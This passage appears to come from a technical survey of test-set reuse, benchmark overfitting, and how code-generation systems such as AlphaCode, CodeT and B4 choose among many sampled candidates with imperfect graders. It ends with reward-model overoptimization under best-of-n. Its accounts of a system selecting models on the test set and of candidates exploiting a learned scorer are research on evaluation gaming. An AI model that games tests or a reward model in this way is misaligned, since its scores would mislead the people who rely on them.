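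Hardt and Recht give two reasons why reuse does less harm than the theory allows. Good models tend to get the same examples right, so a long series of them explores far fewer possibilities than a series of random lists. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, which limits feedback in roughly the way the Ladder does. Results from image recognition support this view. When researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used benchmarks, the models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), but small differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop.

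Small test sets are still risky. By 2024, the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With that many scores on so few tasks, even the bound for submissions fixed in advance allows errors of up to 25 points.

Detailed feedback is another risk. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks that each cover several tasks. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. A false win meant that the result ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. False wins occurred in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall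 score, and in 95.2% when it gave task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten. With many tasks, a submission can be the best in many ways, so publishing only improvements withholds much less information. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

### A search that read the test set

A single program can overuse a test set within a minute. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own system, Orcetra, which tries many prediction models on a table of data and keeps the best. They had compared it with two established tools, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties.

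Orcetra had scored every model on the test set and reported the highest score, while its rivals chose their models on training data and used the test set once. It had also overrun the time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds against 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML. Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets, chosen at random. This time Orcetra chose its model on a validation set taken from the training data and used the test set only for the final score. They also enforced the time limit from outside the tools and gave each tool the same share of the processor. On those datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either rival.

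Most of that fall in win rate came from the computing time. To isolate the effect of peeking, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches both ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when it chose on the test set and 32.7% when it chose on the validation set. Peeking therefore accounted for 4.8 points of the total fall of about 25.

Peeking added 0.27 percentage points to accuracy on average. It added nothing on two thirds of the classification datasets, because both methods led to the same test score, and as much as 3.25 points on one. A formula that treats the models' errors as independent had predicted 1.30 points, but models scored on the same examples share much of the chance error in their scores. Even a small bias can decide a close contest, and Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original comparison was only 0.10 points.

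### One task, pass or fail

A grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less than a leaderboard. Suppose a deterministic procedure has up to k tries at one task and stops at the first pass. It can pass on any of the k tries or fail them all, so there are k + 1 possible histories. With 50 tries there are 51, so the verdicts reveal at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits.

A procedure that stops at the first success doesn't adapt its choices to the grader's answers. It makes a seventh try only if the first six have failed, so there is only one possible seventh submission. Anyone who knew the procedure and the candidate pool could list every submission in advance. The simple bound for fixed submissions therefore applies. If each wrong candidate has at most a probability q of passing, the chance that any of k wrong candidates passes is at most kq.

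Partial scores change this, because a system can respond differently to a near miss and a complete failure. Suppose the grader reports how many of ten tests a program passed, and the procedure stops when all ten pass. Fifty tries then allow about 10⁵⁰ histories, or up to 166 bits. If the grader reports which tests failed, the limit is about 500 bits. If it shows only the best score so far, as the Ladder does, the limit drops to 36 bits. Real scores usually reveal less than these limits because many are predictable. Partial scores can also help a system find a correct answer, which is why some systems use olympiad scores to refine their programs.

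Capping submissions also limits accidental acceptances, even when the system learns nothing from the verdicts. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, ten independent wrong tries have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one accepted, and 50 have a 39.5% chance.

On hard tasks, these accidents can make up much of the reported success. Suppose a system submits ten candidates for each of 100 tasks, and only ten tasks have a correct candidate. The grader will also accept a wrong candidate on about nine of the other 90 tasks, so the system appears to solve about 19 tasks when it has solved only ten.

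The independence assumption matters because if all ten candidates make the same mistake, the hidden tests either catch it or miss it, and the chance of a wrong acceptance stays at 1%. Varying the candidates raises both the chance that one is correct and the chance that a wrong one passes the tests.

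## 2021–2023: ten submissions from up to a million programs

In 2021, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to evaluate Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) listed pass@k as a principal metric. Because only one of the k programs has to be correct, a high pass@k takes variety as well as quality. A language model's *temperature* setting controls how random its samples are. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The average program was worse at 0.8, but a hundred of them covered more possibilities.

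A programmer who uses Codex to complete code in an editor wants one suggestion and usually has no tests for choosing it. Choosing by average log-probability raised Codex-S's score on HumanEval, but choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random, perhaps because every extra token lowers the total, which penalizes longer programs. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to describe programs in words, and picked the program that made the original task description most probable. This method beat picking at random but not choosing by average log-probability.

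Example tests were far more useful. On APPS, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three example tests, and submitted one of the survivors:

| APPS difficulty | One random program | One program that passed the examples | All 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

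A single filtered submission passed the grader on most of the problems that a thousand submissions would have passed. But the APPS grader was weak, and an audit by Li and colleagues found that most of the programs it accepted were wrong. If the hidden tests catch few errors that the examples miss, nearly every program that passes the examples will also pass the grader, and filtering will look more effective than it is.

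### Ten tries as a portfolio

Kulal and colleagues had allowed their system one final program. Li and colleagues gave AlphaCode ten submissions per problem, which they considered comparable to what human contestants use. The cap stood in for the contest penalty on wrong submissions. They also compared systems at the same pool size N, because the solve rate rises with N.

With one submission, the best choice is the program most likely to be correct. Each additional submission raises the chance of success only by the probability that it is correct and all the others are wrong. Suppose a problem statement has three possible readings, A, B and C, which are right with probability 60%, 30% and 10%, and any program written for the right reading is correct. Submitting one program for A and one for B succeeds 90% of the time, while submitting two for A succeeds only 60% of the time. The second program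 for A is twice as likely to be correct as the program for B, but it adds nothing because it is correct only when the first one is.

Real programs also have bugs, so suppose a program for the right reading works with probability q, independently of the others. After one program for A, a second adds 0.6 × q(1 − q) to the chance of success, since the first must fail and the second must work. A program for B instead adds 0.3 × q, which is more whenever q is above one half. With q = 0.7, submitting one program each for A and B succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 55% for two programs for A. With q = 0.4, the figures are 36% and 38%, so two programs for A are slightly better.

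### From a million programs to ten

Li and colleagues drew up to a million programs per problem from AlphaCode's largest model, which had 41 billion parameters. To keep the programs varied, they generated half in Python and half in C++. They also varied the labels at the top of each problem. The model was trained on problems headed by a difficulty rating and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", which Codeforces adds after each contest. New problems don't have these labels, so they added random ones, different for each sample.

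The tags changed which algorithms the model wrote. One Codeforces problem has a one-line solution using a little number theory, though contestants may be tempted to try every possibility. In runs of about 2,000 samples each, the model found 29 correct programs when the tag was "number theory" and 9 when it was "brute force". With ten submissions from 1,024 samples, a one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of the validation problems when every sample had its own random tags, 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared one random set, and 13.3% when it was given the true tags. Varying the random tags across samples therefore worked about as well as giving the true ones.

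The system then ran every program on the problem's example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed more than 99% of them. The validation problems had 1.5 example tests on average. For the largest model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, or about 7,300 out of a million, though the share varied enormously between problems. At least one program passed the example tests on 108 of the 117 validation problems, but the full system solved only about 40 of the problems with ten submissions.

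To choose among the survivors, Li and colleagues trained another model to write test inputs from a problem statement. The system clustered up to 8,192 programs by their behaviour on 50 such inputs. Clustering doesn't require knowing the right outputs, since it only compares the programs with one another. On the Backspace problem, the strings "abc" and "a" would separate the lazy program, which prints NO, from a correct one, which prints YES, but the comparison wouldn't show which of them is right.

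The clusters were imperfect. Some generated inputs broke the rules of the problem. Correct programs can behave differently on such inputs, which splits them into several clusters. Other inputs were too easy and left wrong programs in the same cluster as correct ones.

AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and took a program it had not yet submitted. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

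### What filtering and clustering added

Without filtering, the solve rate with ten submissions stayed flat as the number of samples grew. With filtering, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems from 1,000 samples, 23.9% from 10,000, 28.2% from 100,000 and 31.8% from a million. Each tenfold increase in samples raised the solve rate by less than the one before.

Clustering then improved the choice among the survivors, by an amount that depended on the pool:

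| Candidates (N) | 1B model, validation: filtering only | 1B model, validation: with clustering | 41B model, test: filtering only | 41B model, test: with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% | – | – |

The number of samples that passed the examples probably explains the pattern for the billion-parameter model. On average, 0.59% passed. That is about six in a thousand, so the system could often submit all of them within its limit of ten. Out of a million samples, about 5,900 passed, and the choice of which ten to submit mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues trained several copies of this model, and the 95% intervals at a million samples do not overlap (23.1–24.4% and 27.5–29.3%).

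The evidence for the 41-billion-parameter model is weaker because it comes from one trained model. Its gain of 1.9 points on the test set is about three problems out of 165. The gain on the validation set at the same pool size was 3.6 points, but Li and colleagues had used that set to choose the number of inputs and programs for clustering, so the winner's curse may explain some of the difference.

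Their choice of a system for the Codeforces trial fits the same pattern. They chose a mixture of programs from the 41-billion and 9-billion models because it solved 35.5% of the validation problems from a million samples, compared with 34.2% for the larger model alone. The mixture had no real advantage on the test set, where it solved 29.7% against the larger model's 29.6% with 100,000 samples, and 24.3% against 25.4% with 10,000.

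Even with clustering, AlphaCode scored far below the pass@N ceiling. For many problems, the pool evidently contained an acceptable program that was not among the ten submissions. But the true gap may be somewhat smaller than it looked, because an imperfect grader inflates pass@N more than it inflates the ten-submission score.

### Codeforces with and without the cap

Li and colleagues then tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They submitted its programs after the contests ended and worked out where it would have ranked, taking time and penalties into account. With ten submissions per problem, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode, averaged across the contests. That corresponded to an estimated rating of 1238, within the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. With no cap on submissions, 48.8%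 did better.

The capped average comes from three runs, one of which went badly, while the uncapped average comes from only the later two. In those two runs, 51.4% of contestants did better than the capped system, so removing the cap improved the ranking by about 2.5 points, not 5.5.

AlphaCode used an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem with the cap and 28.8 without it. A few extreme cases account for most of the increase. Of the 42 solutions from the two uncapped runs, 35 took no more than ten submissions, including 24 that took only one. The other seven took between 11 and 360.

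Luck in selection mattered even on easy problems. One problem with the lowest difficulty rating, 800, took 346 submissions to solve in one run and 8 in another, and in the run capped at ten submissions, all ten failed. Li and colleagues used the same programs in all three runs and changed only the order of the samples, the generated test inputs and the random picks within clusters. The pool held a correct program every time, but the selection rule sometimes ranked it hundreds of places down.

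AlphaCode also had a small advantage over human contestants. When a problem accepted several different answers, Li and colleagues replaced the output in the example test with the most common answer among human solutions. This made the filter more accurate and affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

### Checking the grader

Codeforces judged those submissions with its full set of tests. Researchers who collect tests from the site get a weaker set, because the site shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters. This helps explain why so many wrong programs passed the tests in Li and colleagues' raw data.

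Li and colleagues added tests to their dataset, CodeContests, by making small changes to existing test inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct human programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204. They also dropped validation and test problems that had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always prints YES could pass those.

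These changes cut the share of wrong programs in the audit from 62% to 4%. But 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits, so the Codeforces judge would have rejected them. Slow programs may explain why, in validation, the largest model appeared to solve 32% of the eight hardest problems but only 8% of a much easier group. It solved none of the hardest test problems.

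The 4% is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the tests accept a much larger share of all wrong programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the CodeContests tests on human submissions with known verdicts, and the tests rejected only 76–78% of the wrong ones. Both figures can be right, because the 4% also depends on how many of the submitted programs were wrong. Wrong human submissions are probably also harder to catch than wrong samples from a model, because contestants usually try the examples before they submit.

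The added tests also caused the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. For *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program for each problem to check whether test inputs obey the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed this check. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct human submissions. They attribute this to the invalid inputs and to the lack of special checkers for problems with several right answers, such as finding a valid order for tasks that depend on one another.

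Nearly all the problems in the dataset are training problems, so we can learn little from this count about AlphaCode's validation and test scores. But those scores have a related flaw. About a quarter of the validation problems accept several answers, and Li and colleagues counted only the most common human answer as correct, so a correct program can fail.

More tests make a grader stricter. In *OJBench* (2025), another benchmark of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests rose. But a stricter grader isn't necessarily accurate, and even a large number of random tests can miss special cases. *AetherCode* (2025) therefore checks its tests against a collection of programs already known to be right or wrong. The tests accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one. This is better evidence of accuracy than the number of tests, although a new model may make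 mistakes that no program in the collection makes.

### AlphaCode 2 and its learned scorer

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes AlphaCode's successor, which was built on the Gemini Pro model. AlphaCode 2 also generated up to a million programs per problem, but it used several differently trained models and wrote only in C++. Filtering on the example tests removed about 95% of the programs, compared with over 99% for AlphaCode, and left an average of 50,000. The system clustered these by their outputs on generated inputs and kept the ten largest clusters.

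AlphaCode had picked a program from each cluster at random. AlphaCode 2 still used cluster size to choose which behaviours to try, but it submitted the program that a reward model scored highest in each of the ten clusters. The reward model was a second version of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate the probability that a program is correct. It could help only where programs that agreed on the generated inputs differed in some other way, such as in speed or on a rare case that those inputs missed.

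On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants and that the original would have beaten 46%. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest (The Decoder, 2025).

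The AlphaCode 2 technical report gives no result without the scorer, so the scorer's contribution at a million samples is unclear. Better programs clearly account for much of the improvement, since AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode with a million. If 5% of 100 programs pass the examples, a system with ten submissions can submit all five. Better visible checks still helped at full scale. When human programmers specified extra properties for the filter to test, the estimated ranking rose from the 85th percentile to above the 90th.

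## 2022–2026: when agreement among candidates signals correctness

AlphaCode tried programs from its largest clusters first, on the assumption that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. Three other methods from 2022 applied the same assumption to final answers, to program outputs and to tests the model writes itself.

### Counting answers, outputs and tests

*Self-consistency*, described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), has a model write many chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems with a single chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. Weighting each vote by the average probability the model gave its chain made almost no difference (74.1%), because those probabilities were similar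 for all the chains.

The correct answer can win a vote among candidates without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The correct answer still wins if the model's wrong answers are spread across many different answers.

Programs are harder to compare, because two programs with different text can do the same thing. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, ran the programs and compared their outputs. Their rule, MBR-Exec, picks the program p with the lowest total loss against all the candidates q:

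total loss of p = Σ ℓ(p, q), where ℓ(p, q) is 0 if p and q give the same output on every test input, and 1 otherwise.

With this all-or-nothing loss, the rule picks a program from the largest cluster. A program that crashes matches no other program, including others that crash. Like AlphaCode's clustering, the rule needs no expected outputs, and Shi and colleagues used only one input per problem. On Spider, a benchmark that turns questions into database queries, a random sample was right 48.5% of the time, while the rule's choice from 25 samples was right 63.6% of the time. Part of such gains comes from dropping programs that crash, which also helped the other selection rules they tried. Choosing by average log-probability got worse with more samples because it favoured programs with needless repetition.

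CodeT adds tests that the model writes itself, each with an input and an expected output. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and

score of a group = number of programs in it × number of tests they pass.

Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, and a single program that passes four tests scores 4. Counting tests alone would have picked the single program. Bei Chen and colleagues also tested an AlphaCode-style ranking by cluster size. These are their HumanEval results for the strongest Codex model, with 100 programs per problem:

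| Submissions (k) | Random programs | Largest clusters | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% |
| 2 | – | 64.1% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 84.4% | 86.6% |

CodeT's lead over ranking by size is about 11 points with one or two submissions, but only about 2 with ten. CodeT also needs accurate tests. CodeGen, a weaker model, wrote less accurate ones, and with ten submissions its programs scored higher under ranking by size (64.4%) than under CodeT (59.3%).

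### When the largest clusters include the right one

Suppose the model produces the correct behaviour with probability c and various wrong behaviours with probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. As the pool grows, each behaviour's share of it approaches its probability, so the clusters end up in order of these probabilities. If the test inputs separate all the behaviours and there are no ties, submitting one program from each of the k largest clusters succeeds when

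fewer than k wrong behaviours have a probability above c.

The correct share can therefore be tiny. What matters is how the wrong programs are distributed. With c = 2%:

| The wrong programs | Rank of the correct cluster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 behaviours at about 0.1% each | 1st | k = 1 succeeds |
| One shared misreading at 10%, the rest scattered | 2nd | k = 1 fails, k = 2 succeeds |
| Ten shared misreadings at 5% each, the rest scattered | 11th | k = 10 fails |

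Correct programs also stand out only if the pool contains enough of them. With 100 candidates in the first case, the pool contains two correct programs on average, and none 13% of the time. The wrong programs form four or five matching pairs by coincidence. With 1,000 candidates, the correct cluster has about 20 programs, while the largest wrong cluster usually has five or six.

The second case occurs in practice. One HumanEval problem asks for a list sorted in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means the first value plus the last, but the programs in CodeT's top group added up the whole list. The correct group came second, so a second submission would have solved the problem. Bei Chen and colleagues found that on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, an older Codex model had written a correct program but CodeT's top group was wrong. They attributed about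 a fifth of these failures to ambiguous descriptions, untested special cases, missing import statements and similar issues, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

### More samples of the same mistake

Drawing more candidates doesn't fix a shared misreading. In the second case above, a pool of 1,000 contains about 20 correct programs and 100 with the misreading, and a pool of 10,000 contains about ten times as many of each. A single random program is right 2% of the time, but the largest cluster in a big pool is almost never right, because the correct programs can realistically outnumber the misread ones by luck only when the pool is small.

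For this reason, voting over more samples can first raise accuracy and then lower it. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Half the questions are easy, with 80% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 45% correct. One sample is right 62.5% of the time on average. A vote over nine samples is right 68% of the time, because accuracy rises to 98% on the easy questions and falls only to 38% on the hard ones. Beyond that, accuracy can barely rise on the easy questions but keeps falling on the hard ones. With 101 samples, accuracy on the hard questions is about 16% and the average is 58%. The average approaches 50% as more samples are added. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that accuracy always improves with more samples, but this holds only if wrong answers don't outnumber the correct one on too many questions.

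Voting often stops improving as more samples are added. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, the vote's accuracy stayed at 59%, while the share of sample pools containing a correct answer rose from 78.8% to 82.5%. Some of that rise is probably due to lucky guesses, since each question had six options.

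### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose among the wrong options at random. The models agreed substantially more often than that, up to 97% of the time for two related Llama models. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and between more accurate models. Samples from a single model share all of these features, so their errors probably overlap at least as much.

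*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that doesn't show that the group knew the answers, because 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if each question has four options.

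Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

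### Test inputs decide what counts as agreement

AlphaCode's clusters sometimes mixed wrong programs with correct ones because the test inputs were too easy. If two programs behave differently on 1% of valid inputs, 50 random inputs will miss the difference 61% of the time. With too few inputs, programs with different mistakes can also end up in one large cluster.

Invalid inputs have the opposite effect and can separate correct programs. If a problem guarantees a non-empty list, one correct program may crash on an empty list while another returns zero, and neither is wrong. If 2% of candidates are correct, a few such inputs could split them into four clusters of 0.5% each. A cluster of programs that share a misreading of the problem would then outrank all four with only 1% of candidates.

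The SEP method in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first drops candidate programs that fail the example tests. It then treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to look for a value on which two programs behave differently. If the solver finds none within a time limit, it puts them in the same cluster. On one problem, all ten candidates passed the examples, but the list [0, 0, −1] made one program return 0 and another return 1. The largest cluster contained seven programs, all correct.

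With ten candidates and one submission, the averages across seven models were:

| Benchmark | Random program | CodeT | SRank | SEP | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

HumanEval+ adds more hidden tests to HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench is a set of recent contest problems. SRank (2024) extends CodeT by also measuring how much the groups of candidates overlap.

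SEP's lead depends on the example tests. Without them, its averages fell by 4.4 and 4.0 points, to slightly below those of CodeT and SRank. The number of pools whose largest cluster was mostly wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. Even careful clustering cannot remove mistakes that programs share, but the example tests remove some of them before the programs are counted.

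More accurate clusters made little difference to the final choice. Restricting the solver to valid inputs raised the accuracy of its pairwise decisions on LiveCodeBench from 72% to 87%, but the share of correct submissions stayed at about 65%. Splitting or merging clusters affects that share only when it changes which program the system submits.

### Choosing with unreliable tests

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied in *B4* how to choose a program when both the programs and the tests may be wrong and the system sees only which programs pass which tests. In their model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A wrong program passes each correct test with one fixed probability and each wrong test with another, independently of everything else.

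If the tests stay the same while the number of wrong programs grows, one of them will eventually pass as many tests as the correct programs do, so simply counting the tests passed fails in a large pool. CodeT's accuracy instead approaches either 100% or zero as the pool grows. It approaches 100% if the correct group's share of the pool, multiplied by the number of tests the group passes, is higher than the same product for every wrong group. If 2% of the programs are correct and 10% share a misreading of the problem, the correct programs would have to pass more than five times as many tests as the misread ones, which is unlikely if the model also misreads the problem when it writes the tests.

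B4 uses evidence that CodeT ignores. If a group is correct, the tests it fails are wrong, and other programs should rarely pass them. For each group, B4 assumes that its n programs and the m tests they pass are the correct ones, out of N programs and M tests in total. It then calculates how well this explains the results:

score = B(a + 1, A − a + 1) × B(d + 1, D − d + β) × B(n + α, N − n + 1) × B(m + α, M − m + 1).

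Here a is the number of times that programs outside the group pass one of the m tests, out of A = (N − n)m chances, and d is the number of times they pass one of the remaining tests, out of D = (N − n)(M − m) chances. The Beta function B(x, y), which is the integral of t^(x−1)(1 − t)^(y−1) from 0 to 1, comes from averaging over the unknown probabilities. A large β penalizes groups whose failed tests other programs often pass, and a large α favours groups with many programs and tests.

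Mouxiang Chen and colleagues compared the rules on APPS problems where some, but fewer than half, of 50 Codex programs were correct. With one submission, the success rates were:

| APPS difficulty | Random | Largest cluster | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 (three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 17.6% | 15.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 46.6–48.3% |
| Interview | 11.2% | 8.0% | 22.4% | 30.6% | 35.1–35.9% |
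| Competition | 7.0% | 2.5% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 21.9–24.0% |

Ranking by size did worse than picking at random at every level. The cluster-rank condition predicts this when shared mistakes are more common than correct programs. B4's advantage was smaller on easier problems, and one of its settings did slightly worse than CodeT on HumanEval with Codex.

As a shortcut, B4 treats each group as entirely correct or entirely wrong. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) replaced this shortcut with the exact probability that each program is correct under the same model. On 1,345 pools of 16 programs, this never changed the choice at B4's three default settings. Across 80 settings, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices, raising expected success in four cases and lowering it in five. More exact arithmetic therefore doesn't help much, and any improvement has to come from better tests or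 assumptions.

In one of those 85 changes, neither B4 nor the exact calculation could choose a correct program, because all 16 programs failed the hidden tests. Twelve of them passed only the first of 15 generated tests, and one passed all 15. B4 chose the program that passed all 15, and the exact calculation chose the group of twelve.

Cai also found 156 pools in which programs that passed all the available hidden tests disagreed on the generated tests. B4 assumes that correct programs can't disagree in this way. The hidden tests may have missed some mistakes, since each pool had at most eight, or correct programs may have behaved differently.

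### When the correct answer is in the minority

If a wrong behaviour is more common than the correct one, a system with one submission needs evidence other than popularity, such as better tests. Bei Chen and colleagues took programs from InCoder, a weak model, and selected among them using tests written by the strongest Codex model. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, this raised CodeT's success rate from 34.4% to 50.3%. But a random program from the stronger model was right 58.1% of the time, so using that model to write the program would have been better.

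*Selecting or Solving?* separates these two effects by testing each judge with and without the candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54.1% of the video questions correctly by itself and 62.0% when it watched the video and chose among Qwen's eight answers, compared with 58.9% for voting. Phi-3.5-V, a much weaker model, improved from 32.5% to 51.8% with the candidates but still scored below voting.

A system can also score candidates by working backwards from their answers. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer. At test time, the system picks the candidate whose reasoning is most probable under this inverse model, given its answer. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, selection accuracy was 96.9%, against 75.3%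 for voting. Both models had only 0.6 billion parameters. Countdown is a favourable case, because a puzzle can have several correct expressions that split the vote, and each expression reveals much of the reasoning behind it. A few lines of code could also check every candidate exactly, so the result doesn't show how well the method works where no such check exists.

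## 2022–2026: choosing by a learned score, and when more candidates make the choice worse

A reward model can pick the correct answer even when a wrong one is more common, because it scores each candidate separately. But a larger pool of candidates is also more likely to contain an answer that the model overrates.

Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it takes many quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then ran best-of-n with the small models' scores and checked the gold score of each winner.

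The gold score first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. The curve had a simple form:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the distance between the answers best-of-n selects and the base model's answers, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

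They attribute the two constants to different errors. Random noise in the scores mostly affects α. It causes the ordinary winner's curse, which doesn't make larger pools harmful. The fall in quality, and so β, comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model scored accurately. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may reward length far past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at about the same distance.

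The main limitation is that no human judged the answers. The gold model's scores may differ from people's preferences, and the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base model. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns. The usual formula is

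divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula follows from replacing each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the base model's answers. A random candidate's percentile is uniform, and the highest of N has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

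The divergence therefore grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If quality peaks at a divergence of 2, which takes 19 candidates, Gao and colleagues' curve falls back to the base model's level at a divergence of 8, which takes about 8,100.

The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. That is reasonable for long texts with finely graded scores, but short answers repeat and some judges use only a few score levels. With ties, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If the top-scoring answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, best-of-n almost always returns it when n is very large, so the divergence approaches log 50, about 3.9, while the formula's value keeps growing.

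### How much data the reward model has

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data raised the peak, but they found no clean law for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the peak grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

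Their argument starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In their model, true quality is normally distributed and independent across answers, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer. If a fraction p of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, the system can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM answers. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like √(2 log(2pM)), so larger pools stop helping once the divergence reaches about log(pM).

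To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each trained reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest quality reached at any pool size. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell them apart. For two larger reward models, the results favoured √(log M). In either case, more data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

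### A race between two upper tails

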